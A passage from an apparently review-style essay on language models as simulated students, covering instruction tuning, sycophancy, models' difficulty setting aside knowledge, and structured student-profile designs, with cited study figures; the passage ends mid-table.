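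Repeating the training from the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model is probably the best available test of whether the assistant's voice persists. The resulting model scored only 57% on the human-likeness test, so traces of the assistant's style survived even training on hundreds of thousands of human conversations. The training could still make the model hold to its role, however. It avoided answering its own question 95% of the time, slightly more often than the version trained from the base model, and kept to its original question 98% of the time, compared with 95% for the other version.

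One result in the same study contradicts Kang and colleagues. Before any training on human messages, the Llama base model predicted people's chat messages much worse than the instruction-tuned version did, with a perplexity of 98 compared with 26. Formatting may be the reason, because base models have had little practice with the markers that chat systems place around each turn, whereas Kang and colleagues gave theirs plain transcripts. The base model with eight billion parameters also did far worse than one with one billion, which would be odd if the figures simply measured knowledge of how people write.

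A cooperative simulated user can make an assistant look better than it is. As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of maths and programming tasks when a second copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. However, UserLM-8b mentioned only 77% of the necessary information in the maths problems, compared with 97% for GPT-4o, and an assistant can rarely solve a word problem when one of the numbers is missing. Real users also leave things out, but the experiment did not include any, so it does not show how often they do.

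### What teachers noticed

Teachers who have worked with simulated students describe something like the polite, tireless pupil that the argument predicts. In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers and tutors who had held an average of 35 text conversations with simulated sixth-graders. GPT-3.5 Turbo played the pupils. It first produced a wrong solution to a word problem and then had to act as a pupil who believed the solution was correct.

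Ten of the 12 teachers found the simulated pupils attentive, whereas their own classes include children with very little interest in being there. Eight noticed little emotion in the simulated pupils. The teachers said that real pupils often feel frustrated, afraid or embarrassed when they are confused. Eight teachers had pupils who go quiet or give up, but the simulated pupils always tried again. The simulated pupils' language was often too complex for children, and two teachers mentioned that these pupils relied heavily on formulas.

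The simulated pupils also talked too much, writing 68% of the words in the collection of conversations that the interviews drew on. In comparable records of real lessons and tutoring, students contributed between 12% and 34%.

This evidence is weaker on whether simulated pupils give up their mistakes too easily. One teacher remarked that a human student would not immediately abandon a solution, and Martynova and colleagues report that the simulated pupils sometimes agreed too readily. But others were too stubborn, and in written comments several teachers were frustrated that a pupil was stuck on the same solution. Teachers rated 79% of the 2,861 conversations as typical of a sixth-grader. They resolved the pupil's confusion in 83% of these, but in only 43% of the untypical ones, which were also longer. The pupils who seemed less realistic therefore often made no progress, although in the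 interviews most teachers recognised being stuck as ordinary behaviour.

The interviews cannot show that instruction tuning caused any of this, because the teachers did not try a base model. All but one of the teachers suspected that emotions were missing partly because they were reading text and could not see a face. The prompt described each pupil by name, gender and type of confusion, so nothing in it would have led the model to portray boredom or fear.

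### Simulated pupils with ADHD

If a model slips back into its assistant voice while playing a role, a simulated pupil should become more orderly as a conversation goes on. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, tested whether such roles stay stable by telling five models to play students with different levels of ADHD symptoms (inattention, restlessness and impulsiveness). Each simulated student talked to a simulated friend about the school day for nine turns. After every three turns, the model playing the student filled in a questionnaire about itself in the role, and three of the five models rated the symptoms visible in those turns without seeing the role's instructions. Both scores ran from 0 to 36.

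For students with strong symptoms, the self-ratings barely changed between the first and last check, but the observers' ratings fell by 4.0 points. The model still described itself as inattentive when asked, but it showed less and less inattention in what it said to the friend.

When the researchers replaced the friend with fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework, the observers' ratings fell by only 0.1 points, about 97% less than with the friend. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that a free conversation may drift towards subjects that give the student little occasion to show symptoms. The fixed questions kept providing such occasions, so the small decline fits this explanation better than the idea that the model gradually stopped playing the role.

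The experiment doesn't prove that misconceptions fade in the same way. In a subtraction lesson, almost every problem that requires borrowing gives a simulated pupil another chance to make the mistake, so a lack of chances can't explain why the pupil stops making it. The researchers also tested only models that companies had already trained as assistants, so they could not isolate the effect of that training.

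### Is it sycophancy?

Sycophancy means agreeing with people to please them. One common explanation is that human raters prefer replies that share their views, so assistant training makes such replies more likely. Martynova and colleagues use the word for pupils who agreed too readily with the teacher. Naous and colleagues suspect sycophancy when a simulated user accepts a change of subject. Do and colleagues apply the idea to simulated students who drop their misconception after any kind of correction.

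Suppose a simulated pupil has answered 63 for 82 − 25, and the teacher wrongly says the answer is 67. A model that simply agreed with her would answer 67. A model that solved the problem again would give the correct answer, 57. A pupil who really believed in subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column would defend 63 or get confused.

None of these studies ran that test, but Do and colleagues came close by giving the models feedback about a mistake the student had not made. Following such feedback should not usually lead to the right answer, yet the models usually reached it, and rarely by simply agreeing with the teacher.

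"Sycophancy" therefore describes at most half of what happens. Deference to the teacher may well explain why the model gives up 63, since being told that the answer was wrong was usually enough, but to reach 57 the model has to know how to subtract. "Re-solving", a term Do and colleagues also use, describes the whole pattern more accurately.

Calling the problem sycophancy matters because it suggests a remedy. Developers try to reduce sycophancy by training assistants to stand by correct answers when a user objects. This training teaches a model to defend the correct answer, 57, which doesn't help it defend the student's wrong answer, 63. The model might play a student who resists a mistaken teacher, but for the wrong reason.

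### Would a base model keep the misconception?

The main weakness of the case against instruction tuning is that the evidence from base models is about how people talk. A model can write remarks indistinguishable from a real pupil's and still borrow correctly whenever a subtraction problem requires it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they think both base and instruction-tuned models struggle to "unknow" what they know. They say base models reproduce many typical human errors and faulty methods, but usually less often than people do. They give no measurements for either claim.

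They propose a more elaborate tandem, in which the supervising model would estimate how likely a person with the given background is to know a fact or method, and let the base model use it with that probability. Otherwise, it would prompt the base model to try again without it. If 40% of third-graders could borrow, for instance, it would accept the answer 57 in 40% of cases. As with a forgetting curve, the program would have to make this decision once for each pupil and keep to it.

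The base model must also produce the right mistake, because the supervisor can only choose from the candidates it receives. Suppose 10% of the base model's answers to 82 − 25 are 63. Among eight independent candidates, the chance of at least one 63 is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If only 2% of its answers are 63, the chance falls to 15%. Showing the base model a worksheet on which the pupil has already made the mistake several times would probably raise these figures, but Kang and colleagues have not reported a test of the method on students.

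Research on human decision-making suggests that neither base nor tuned models always imitate people better. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on more than 10,000 human decisions. In multi-round games, such as bargaining and negotiation, base models predicted people's choices better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. But tuned models did better on single-round textbook games, on choices between lotteries, and even on the first round of the longer games.

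Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning pushes a model towards what people ought to do according to theory. This helps when people roughly follow the theory, but hurts once they begin to react to one another, for example by retaliating. A long tutoring conversation also depends on what has already happened, so base models may do better there. But the comparison is loose, because a student with a misconception departs from the textbook answer in the first round.

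Only one of the studies discussed here directly compares base and instruction-tuned models on students' errors. Liu and colleagues examined which wrong options models favour on multiple-choice questions, using both versions of their Llama and Qwen models. The instruction-tuned versions generally matched students' preferences among the wrong options better than the base versions did, particularly among larger models. This suggests that instruction tuning does not erase everything a model has learned about how students go wrong.

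The result does not refute the argument either. Liu and colleagues left the correct option out of the calculation, so a model could match students' preferences among the wrong options while being almost certain of the right one. They did not ask the models to play students, and no teacher responded to the answers. Tuned models may also have an advantage because they are more used to lettered options.

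No published experiment seems to give matched base and instruction-tuned models the same misconception and test whether they keep it when corrected. Do and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models. A suitable experiment would give both models a worksheet on which a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, followed by a teacher's comment and a space for the pupil's next attempt. Both models would continue this text. The tuned model would also do the task with an instruction to play the pupil, to separate the effect of its training from that of the prompt.

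Both models would have to be able to solve the problems when asked directly. Base models are often worse at maths, and a low flip rate means little if the model cannot work out 57. If the base model kept the mistake after an irrelevant comment and the tuned model corrected it, assistant training would be the likely cause. If both corrected it, the cause would be something else. For example, much of the text a base model learns from may show pupils getting the next answer right after a teacher corrects them.

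## Whether a model can set aside what it knows

Instruction tuning may explain why simulated pupils sound like assistants, but a base model has learned to subtract as well. Yuan and colleagues see the deeper problem in that knowledge. They trace the competence paradox to an "irreducible" entanglement between what a model already knows and what it generates, and they say that models, unlike human learners, cannot "unknow" a method. Their argument has roughly four steps:

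1. Training leaves expert methods in a model's weights, and a prompt does not change the weights.
2. These methods influence whatever the model writes, including what it writes in a role.
3. A model playing a novice therefore reasons in ways that the novice could not.
4. Its mistakes are an expert's solutions with an error added, so they do not stay consistent from one problem to the next.

Prompting does leave a model's weights unchanged, although unlearning changes them. Yuan and colleagues ran no experiments to test whether the stored methods influence everything a model writes. Even if they do, the conclusion about mistakes does not follow, because the influence could be too weak to change an answer. A model has also learned how pupils get subtraction wrong, which makes it easier for the model to give the wrong answer 63 for 82 − 25.

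The word "irreducible" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the knowledge is still there after the prompt, which is true but doesn't tell us much about the model's answers. If it instead means that nothing can weaken the knowledge's effect on those answers, Yuan and colleagues contradict it by recommending prompts, limits on what the model may generate and outside programs to counter the effect. The important question for a simulated student is how much of the effect remains, and on which tasks, after the model is told to ignore the knowledge.

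### Rating products that do not exist

The most careful measurement comes from market research, where companies have language models play large numbers of survey respondents, including some who are supposed never to have heard of the product. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so a single rating cannot show whether the model used knowledge that the respondent lacks.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* by pairing each real item with an invented one that had a similar name, such as psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". The same simulated respondent rated both from 1 to 7. Someone who knows nothing about either should rate them about equally on average, so a consistent gap suggests that the model's knowledge of the real item has affected the rating.

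The researchers generated 1,158 candidate names and threw out 697 that at least one of the models marked as familiar. They formed 178 pairs from the rest, covering products, brands and civic organisations. The documented facts were favourable for 88 of the real items and unfavourable for 90.

Five models played the respondents: three versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In the main condition, the prompt stated that the respondent had never heard of the item. The models still rated favourable real items 0.32 points above their twins on average (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41). The average gap ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 across models, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins.

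In a smaller test, with 24 real items and two of the five models, the researchers asked the respondents directly whether they knew the item. Each model answered 96 questions, and the respondents always denied knowing the item. This suggests that asking a simulated pupil whether she has learned to borrow is a poor way to tell whether the model is using borrowing.

A gap of 0.32 is fairly small. When the models played experts who could use what they knew, they rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones. Another condition gives an idea of how much the role achieved. In it, the prompt described respondents who knew little about the field but did not mention the particular item. They gave favourable items 3.89 on average and the twins 3.37, while experts gave the same favourable items 5.51. The role therefore brought the rating about three quarters of the way down from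 the expert's level to the twin's:

(5.51 − 3.89) / (5.51 − 3.37) = 0.76

If knowledge leaks, unfavourable items should score below their twins. On average they scored 0.08 above them, which is indistinguishable from zero, but this average combines opposite results:

| Real item's rating minus its twin's | Favourable items | Unfavourable items |
|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.29 | −0.57 |
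| Food additives | +0.51 | −0.15 |
| Skincare | +0.32 | +0.16 |
| Supplements | +0.33 | +0.18 |
| Brands | +0.51 | +0.63 |
| Civic organisations | +0.05 | +0.24 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model may give a higher rating to anything it recognises as real, and may also raise or lower the rating according to the facts. If F is the effect of familiarity and S the effect of the facts, the gap is F + S for favourable items and F − S for unfavourable ones. By this calculation, the facts matter more for household chemicals (F = −0.14, S = 0.43) and familiarity matters more for brands (F = 0.57, S = −0.06).

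The survey questions fit this explanation. Respondents rated how safe a chemical was to use at home, which depends directly on its documented hazards, but they rated a brand by how likely they were to buy from it. But the calculation assumes that familiarity helps both groups equally and that good and bad facts have equally strong effects. The researchers also grouped the items this way only after seeing the overall average, so the pattern needs a new test.

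The main weakness is that no human respondents rated the pairs. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk may still prefer it to Psyllyer humb, because a husk is part of a plant. The invented names also contained hints, since models with no role to play rated the twins of favourable items 0.79 points above the twins of unfavourable ones, although none of the twins exist. Part of the 0.32 may therefore come from guesses based on the names, which a person without the knowledge would make too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate such guesses from knowledge the models failed to set aside.

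### Predicting events that have already happened

Forecasting allows a better comparison, because researchers can test the same models on events the models really know nothing about. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably read about the outcomes, and the others happened afterwards. A model that can ignore what it knows should do about equally well on both groups.

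They measured each forecast with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions. The older questions were not much easier, since human forecasters scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the newer ones. On questions about late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, which was better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024. But DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on events that neither model could know about.

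The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions, but only 33% for politics and world affairs. Li and colleagues suspect that the outcomes of elections and wars are harder for models to set aside because so much text describes them.

When the models reasoned step by step under the instruction, about 98% of their reasoning texts contained no reference to later events, even though knowledge of those events leaked into their answers. A developer who reads a simulated pupil's working and finds no sign of knowledge the pupil shouldn't have therefore can't be sure that such knowledge didn't affect the answer. The three reasoning models had a larger remaining gap than the other six (0.086 compared with 0.064), but three models are too few to show that reasoning was the cause.

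### Characters who know about the future

Role-played characters can also deny knowing something yet answer a question about it. In *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026), six models played historical characters and answered multiple-choice questions whose options included "I cannot answer that question". In one example, Shakespeare says that he does not know Beth Harmon, the chess player from the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate conversation, he correctly answers that a custodian called Mr Shaibel taught her to play.

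In 87.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 denied knowing a modern person or character but then answered a question about them. For modern objects and ideas, such as smartphones, it did this in 4.5% of cases. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general concepts.

The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. The smartphone question asks what "you" usually do when the battery dies, so it addresses the character. The Beth Harmon question doesn't mention Shakespeare and reads like an ordinary quiz question, so the model may have stopped playing him.

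Answering when the character should not is also different from leaking knowledge, because a character who guesses wrongly is bluffing, as ignorant people do. In about 570 cases, GPT-4o answered a question about someone its character had denied knowing, but only 60 of those answers were correct. GPT-5.5 was right in 519 of 643 cases.

A model can do much better when it is told that the character cannot know the answer. In *TimeChara*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o play characters at a fixed point in a series of novels, such as Harry Potter in his first year at school. They instructed it not to mention anything that happens later, but it handled only 46% of questions about later events correctly. They then had the model first identify which book and chapter the question was about. If the event was still to come, they added that fact to the next prompt, with an instruction that the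 character should not answer. With this step, the model handled 94.5% of these questions correctly.

GPT-4o had the same knowledge with and without the reminder, so most of its original failures came from not detecting or not acting on the character's limits, and a reminder could fix them. However, the reminder also lowered the share of correct answers about events the character had witnessed, from 90% to 83%. The task was also easier than playing a pupil. A character can answer a question about the future by saying that he doesn't know, but a pupil who cannot borrow in subtraction usually writes an answer anyway, and the model has to work out what that answer would be.

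### Solving first and distorting afterwards

Models often work out the right answer before producing a wrong one. In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 to write three wrong options for each of 429 school maths questions, and analysed 240 of the models' reasoning texts. DeepSeek worked out a full correct solution before proposing any wrong options in 92.5% of its texts, and GLM in 97.8%.

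In more than 70% of those cases, the model then departed from the correct solution at a particular step. For example, when given (6 + 9m)/3, a model first found the correct answer, 2 + 3m. It then simulated a pupil who divides only the 6 by 3 and gets 2 + 9m.

This is close to what worries Yuan and colleagues, an expert's solution with an added error, but here it worked quite well. Zengaffinen and colleagues point out that experts on writing exam questions recommend a similar procedure. When the researchers described a pupil's error and asked DeepSeek to solve the problem with that error, its answer fitted the description 92% of the time. Revealing the correct answer in advance also seemed to improve the wrong options slightly, with the share that matched options written by experts rising from 52% to 56%.

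DeepSeek could usually carry out an error from a description, but the models had more trouble choosing which errors pupils were likely to make. On 30 questions where they had done badly, they had rejected wrong answers that fit a plausible mistake, about one per question on average.

A model writing as a pupil has to pretend not to know the answer, unlike someone writing exam options, and the correct solution can end up in the pupil's work. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, call one form of this "correct-then-fudge". In one of their problems, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3 and has 12 left. The package contained 10 spoons, but the pupil's answer is 4.

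The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write this pupil's reasoning. The model set up x − 3 + 5 = 12, correctly found that x = 10, and then subtracted 6 with an explanation that made no sense. No misconception leads to that step, so the reasoning doesn't help predict what the pupil would do on the next problem.

A second model judged 26,584 of the explanations and gave 67% the highest rating for realism. It gave 24% the lowest rating, which was meant for explanations that reasoned correctly and then fudged the answer, and for those with incoherent reasoning.

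Ikram and colleagues also gave models a pupil's faulty working with the final answer removed and told them to continue it without correcting any mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 still reached the correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 20% for OpenAI's much smaller gpt-oss-20b. A model that continued faithfully would also reach the correct answer if the pupil's only mistake was in the missing part, but this cannot explain why Opus reached it so much more often, because all the models received the same problems.

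DeepSeek's 92% and Opus's 70% are hard to compare because both the models and the tasks differed. DeepSeek received a description of the error, while Opus had to recognise the error in the working and carry it forward. A model's knowledge may interfere less when it has an explicit rule to follow.

### People cannot forget on request either

An adult who is asked to forget how to borrow in subtraction cannot do so either, although Yuan and colleagues contrast models with human learners. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people short accounts of events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event had ended. Those who were told judged that ending more likely than people who had read only the account did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Li and colleagues asked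 language models to do something very similar.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) named the effect in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. One group of students forecast companies' earnings from earlier data. Another group knew the actual earnings and was paid for accurately predicting the first group's forecasts. The second group's predictions were biased towards the actual earnings, although this cost them money. When participants traded in a market, the bias fell by about half.

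The curse also affects judgements of difficulty. For her doctoral research at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton (1990) had people tap the rhythms of well-known songs and estimate how often listeners would recognise them. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half, but listeners recognised only 3 of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine the taps without it.

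The models' errors resemble these human ones, since in both cases judgements shift towards what the person or model knows. None of the studies of models gave people the same test, so it is unclear whether people or models are worse at ignoring what they know. If people cannot ignore it completely either, a simulated student does not have to know as little as a real pupil to be useful. It may be enough for the model to play a student as well as a good teacher could.

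### Acting out a wrong rule

A teacher who knows how to subtract can still play a pupil with the smaller-from-larger rule. For 304 − 158, she writes 254. She may know that the answer is 146, but no step of the rule uses that knowledge, so she only has to follow the rule carefully. The players of BUGGY managed to follow wrong rules, and DeepSeek's 92% suggests that a language model often can too.

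This is the best reply to the entanglement argument, and research on historical writing also supports it. In *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), models had to write as people did between 1831 and 1930, for example as an Indian historian in the 1920s. One model, Talkie, was trained on text published before 1930, so it did not have to pretend to be ignorant of later events. On the writing tasks, its better version scored 33 on a scale where authentic passages average 90. GPT-5.6, which knows about later events, scored 72.

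Talkie has only 13 billion parameters, which probably explains much of the difference. It did best on another test, which measured how much probability openly available models gave to authentic answers. The modern models tended towards caricature and used "thee" and "thou" too often in dialogue. Still, GPT-5.6's higher score shows that a model that knows far more than its character can imitate that character better than a model that shares the character's ignorance.

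The reply works best when an explicit mal-rule determines the answer, and it does not help when the rule leaves the answer open. Suppose a pupil pays £1.00 for something that costs 65p and has to work out the change. Taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column gives £1.65. Some pupils would write that down. Others would notice that they cannot get back more than they paid, and others would count up from 65 to 100 instead of using columns. The rule does not determine which of these a particular nine-year-old would do.

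Whoever plays the pupil has to judge what a child would notice, and the curse of knowledge makes this hard. If the pupil has a knowledge gap, the actor faces this problem on every question that needs the missing knowledge. The actor must also judge whether a teacher's hint would be enough. To someone who already understands borrowing, a brief mention of tens can seem like a complete explanation, which may contribute to competence leakage in lessons. Estimating how hard a question is requires the same kind of judgement.

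An experienced teacher can rely partly on observation rather than imagination. If she has watched thirty children work out the change from £1.00, she has some idea how many write £1.65. A model needs that information too, either from a fuller description of the pupil or from records of what real pupils did.

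## Describing the student in more detail

The prompt "Act like a weak student" leaves a language model to decide what the student doesn't know, which mistakes follow from that, and what would change the student's mind. If it decides badly, the cause may be the model's own knowledge or a lack of information about the student. Yuan and colleagues believe that models can't unlearn what they know, but they also blame the description, because a typical prompt doesn't tie the model's replies to a definite state of knowledge. They want developers to write that state down and hold the model to it.

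### What a description has to settle

Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a simulated student:

1. It applies its misconception wherever it is relevant.
2. Its mistakes and explanations follow from the gaps and misconceptions in its description, and stay the same when a question returns with new numbers or in the middle of a conversation.
3. On everything else, it performs at the student's normal level.

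Anna, for example, always takes the smaller digit from the larger when she subtracts, but she adds fractions correctly. A simulated Anna breaks the first requirement if she answers 57 for 82 − 25. She breaks the second if she answers 63 but says she forgot to carry, and the third if she gets 1/2 + 1/3 wrong.

Yuan and colleagues ask developers to publish an epistemic state specification for every simulated student. It states what the student knows and can use at a given moment, where the systematic errors come from, and what changes this state. They distinguish five levels:

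- **E0:** The developer specifies nothing about the student's knowledge.
- **E1:** The student has a fixed list of things it knows or doesn't know, or a fixed set of errors.
- **E2:** The student's knowledge changes with an outside measure of progress, such as a mastery score or a position in the course.
- **E3:** Explicit misconceptions or faulty procedures produce the student's errors.
- **E4:** The developer has fitted the student's knowledge, and the way it changes, to data from real students.

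At three of these levels, Anna's profile could read as follows:

| Level | Profile | Answer to 82 − 25 |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | You are a ten-year-old who is weak at maths. | Anything |
| E1 | Anna knows her subtraction facts and adds fractions correctly. She can subtract larger numbers if no column requires borrowing. She has not learned to borrow and will not learn it in this conversation. | 63, 60 or "I don't know" |
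| E3 | Anna adds fractions correctly. When she subtracts, she takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. She gets 63 for 82 − 25 and 56 for 79 − 23. If someone only tells her to try again, she keeps this rule. If someone shows her how to trade a ten for ten ones, she copies the steps, and she uses them by herself after three correct problems. | 63 |

The E1 profile describes a knowledge gap, so only the E3 profile determines the answer. An E2 profile would add a score for borrowing that rises with practice. An E4 profile would take the "three correct problems" from records of real pupils.

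The levels combine two separate questions, how precisely the profile describes the errors and whether the student learns. On Yuan and colleagues' reporting card, a system can claim a level only if it also meets the criteria for the levels below. E2 requires a state that changes, so Raphael, the simulated third-grader whose profile spelled out his faulty subtraction but ruled out any learning, would rank no higher than E1. Yuan and colleagues don't apply this rule strictly. They call Generative Students, a 2024 simulator by Lu and Wang, a textbook example of E3, although nothing in their account of it suggests that its profiles change.

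They also ran no experiments, so the claim that better specifications produce better simulated students needs support from other work. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* provides some. Its researchers told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite which of five broad algebra skills a student had mastered, was unsure of or had never learned. When playing the weakest student, the model still answered 96.8% of SAT algebra questions correctly. The paper also reports results from Lu and Wang, who instead named individual concepts that a student confused with one another and included worked examples. Their simulated students were right 85.2% of the time on mastered concepts and 11.0% on confused ones. The subjects and models differed, so the extra detail may not be the only reason for the contrast.

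Even an exact description may not be enough, since GPT-5.3-chat kept departing from Raphael's profile. The designs below therefore move some of the decisions out of the model that writes the student's words.

### Predicting the mistake from earlier work

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Imperfection*, built profiles from real students' work. They collected Python exercises from 100 users of an online programming platform, with 50 exercises per student, all from a single week so that the student's knowledge would change little. Forty exercises went into the profile and ten served as the test. The method has three stages, and the same language model carries out every step:

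1. **Build a map of the student's knowledge.** For each past exercise, the model lists the concepts involved, links related ones, and marks each concept "good" or "bad" depending on whether the student made a mistake with it. It then summarises the marks for each concept across all 40 exercises.
2. **Predict what the student will do.** Given a new exercise, the program finds the five most relevant concepts on the map and the past exercise that shares the most of them. From these, the model predicts whether the student will succeed and, if not, what will go wrong.
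3. **Write the student's program and revise it.** The model drafts a program, writes two revised versions, scores how well each fits the prediction, and continues from the better one for up to three rounds.

The map matters in the second stage because exercises with similar wording can require different skills. An exercise on calculating the factorial of a number reads much like one on doubling a number, but a student who can write code to double a number may be unable to write the loop for a factorial.

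The main tests compared predictions with the results of 15 of the real students. GPT-4o correctly predicted success or failure 94% of the time, compared with at most 47% for simpler methods, such as looking up the most similar past exercise. Always predicting the more common result would be right at least half the time, so these simpler methods were a weak comparison. The advantage was also smaller with other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 65% with the map and 61% without it, and GPT-3.5 reached 56% and 54%. It is hard to see why GPT-4o would do so much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 94% result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

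Wu and colleagues also had ten undergraduates rate the simulated programs from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o, programs from the full method averaged 3.75, and programs based on the same predictions but without the revision averaged 3.70, so nearly all the benefit came from predicting the right mistake. When the prediction was poor, revision sometimes made the program less like the student's, because the model kept adjusting it towards the wrong mistake. Weaker students, whose errors matter most to a teacher, were harder to simulate than stronger ones.

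### A student that knows only what it has been taught

Learning by teaching needs a simulated student that starts out ignorant. In *Teach AI How to Code*, Jin, Lee and colleagues (2023) started by trying to create one with an ordinary prompt. Fifteen programming beginners taught GPT-4 binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Two-thirds of them found the conversation awkward because the simulated student was too capable. One said, "He is so much smarter than me." The simulated student explained the material more than twice as often as its tutors did.

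Jin and colleagues then built AlgoBo, which keeps a written store of its knowledge, with one list for facts and another for pieces of code. After each message from the tutor, GPT-4 performs four steps:

1. It extracts new information from the last three messages.
2. It updates the store by adding or correcting entries.
3. It retrieves the entries that are relevant to the conversation.
4. It writes a reply using only those entries.

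If the third step finds nothing, AlgoBo says it is not sure how to do that and asks the tutor to explain.

To check whether the store limited AlgoBo's knowledge, the researchers asked AlgoBo nine multiple-choice questions on each of three algorithms. The table shows the combined results.

| Contents of the store | Correct answers out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A correct explanation | 5 |
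| The explanation and faulty code | 17 |
| The explanation and correct code | 18 |

With an empty store, AlgoBo showed no knowledge, which imitates a knowledge gap better than role-play prompts usually do. The method worked much less well for misconceptions. Given faulty code, AlgoBo should have answered wrongly, especially on the nine questions about code, but it got five of these right, compared with seven when given correct code. This may be partly because the faulty code contained useful pieces, as Jin and colleagues suggest for a similar result.

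Jin and colleagues saw that result when they tested how AlgoBo learned. AlgoBo began with only the explanation and answered 8 questions correctly. Irrelevant conversation left the total at 8. Correct teaching raised it to 26, but false teaching also raised it, to 14. When AlgoBo received true and false information one after the other, it tended to keep the true information. They suspect that GPT-4 favours widespread knowledge, which is usually correct. If so, the model's own knowledge re-enters the student's knowledge at the second step, when GPT-4 selects what the student should remember.

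A later study with 40 beginners as tutors found that conversations with AlgoBo were more productive when it regularly asked "why" and "how" questions and the tutors received advice on their teaching. Both groups taught a version of AlgoBo with the knowledge store, so the study does not show what the store contributed. Nobody compared AlgoBo's errors or learning with those of the beginners who taught it.

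### Drawing right and wrong answers at random

*From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* describes a simulator in which the language model has no part in choosing the answer. The designers divided an algebra textbook into 864 small pieces of knowledge, such as a definition or one step of a procedure. They gave each simulated student a probability of having mastered each piece and listed the pieces that each SAT question requires. They call the resulting profile a stochastic student knowledge graph.

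When the student meets a question, an ordinary program makes two random draws for each required piece. One decides whether the student knows it, and the other whether the student slips. The answer is right only if every step succeeds. If pᵢ is the probability of knowing step i and s is the probability of a slip, then, leaving aside lucky guesses:

P(correct) = p₁(1 − s) × p₂(1 − s) × … × pₖ(1 − s)

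The designers set s at 0.05. If a question has three steps that a student has mastered with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the student's chance of success is (0.9 × 0.95) × (0.8 × 0.95) × (0.3 × 0.95), or about 19%. A lesson that raises the probability for the weakest step to 0.9 raises the chance of success to 56%. Teaching either of the other steps would help much less, so the errors have causes that a lesson can remove.

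A language model writes the student's explanation only after the program has decided the answer. In tests on 377 questions, the near-expert student scored 85%, the average student 58% and the struggling student 44%. When Gemini was prompted in seven different ways, no student scored below 86.5%.

The researchers also made a control with the same number of errors in random places. Its scores were almost identical to the simulator's, but the simulator's errors were more concentrated in the weak skill. For a simulated student who was weak in the early chapters, the error rate was 21.7 percentage points higher on the weak skill than on the others, compared with 6.2 points for the random control and at most 1 point for any prompt.

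This work used five invented profiles and no real students, and the profiles' scores depend heavily on design choices. At first, forgetting any required piece of knowledge led to a wrong answer. The designers then stopped counting forgotten definitions, which raised each profile's score by 14 to 19.5 points. The change is sensible, but only data from real students could show whether it made the scores more realistic.

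The program also draws again for every question, which breaks the requirement that a student make the same mistake on problems of the same form. It should draw once and keep the result, as with a forgetting curve.

The simulator rarely bases a student's wrong answer on the step the student failed. In one question, Alan's car travels 25 miles per gallon, petrol costs $4 a gallon, and he wants to spend $5 less each week. The right equation for m, the number of miles he should cut, is (4/25)m = 5. A student who turns the rate upside down should choose (25/4)m = 5. The designers recorded such links between failed steps and wrong options, but the simulator used one in only 19 of 1,895 responses. For nearly all the other errors, it picked a wrong option at random.

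### Profiles from a student's own history

The hardest test is to predict what a particular student will say next. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Who Am I?*, using 1,775 conversations between human tutors and 670 students on an online maths platform. For each conversation, a language model read the student's results on their last eight questions and their last three tutoring conversations, then wrote a profile in five parts: knowledge of each topic, recent progress, misconceptions, typical behaviour in conversation, and writing style. A second model received the profile and the conversation so far and wrote the student's next message.

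The researchers trained the first model to write profiles that made the students' real messages easier to predict, and trained the second on real conversations to write as students do. They then checked whether each simulated message matched the real one in what it did, such as giving an answer or admitting confusion; in whether it was right or wrong; and, if the student was wrong, in the mistake it contained.

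| Simulator | Same kind of message | Both right or both wrong | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, list of mastered topics | 42.7% | 43.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4, profile adapted from Wu and colleagues | 47.5% | 46.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4, student's full history | 49.5% | 46.6% | 9.4% |
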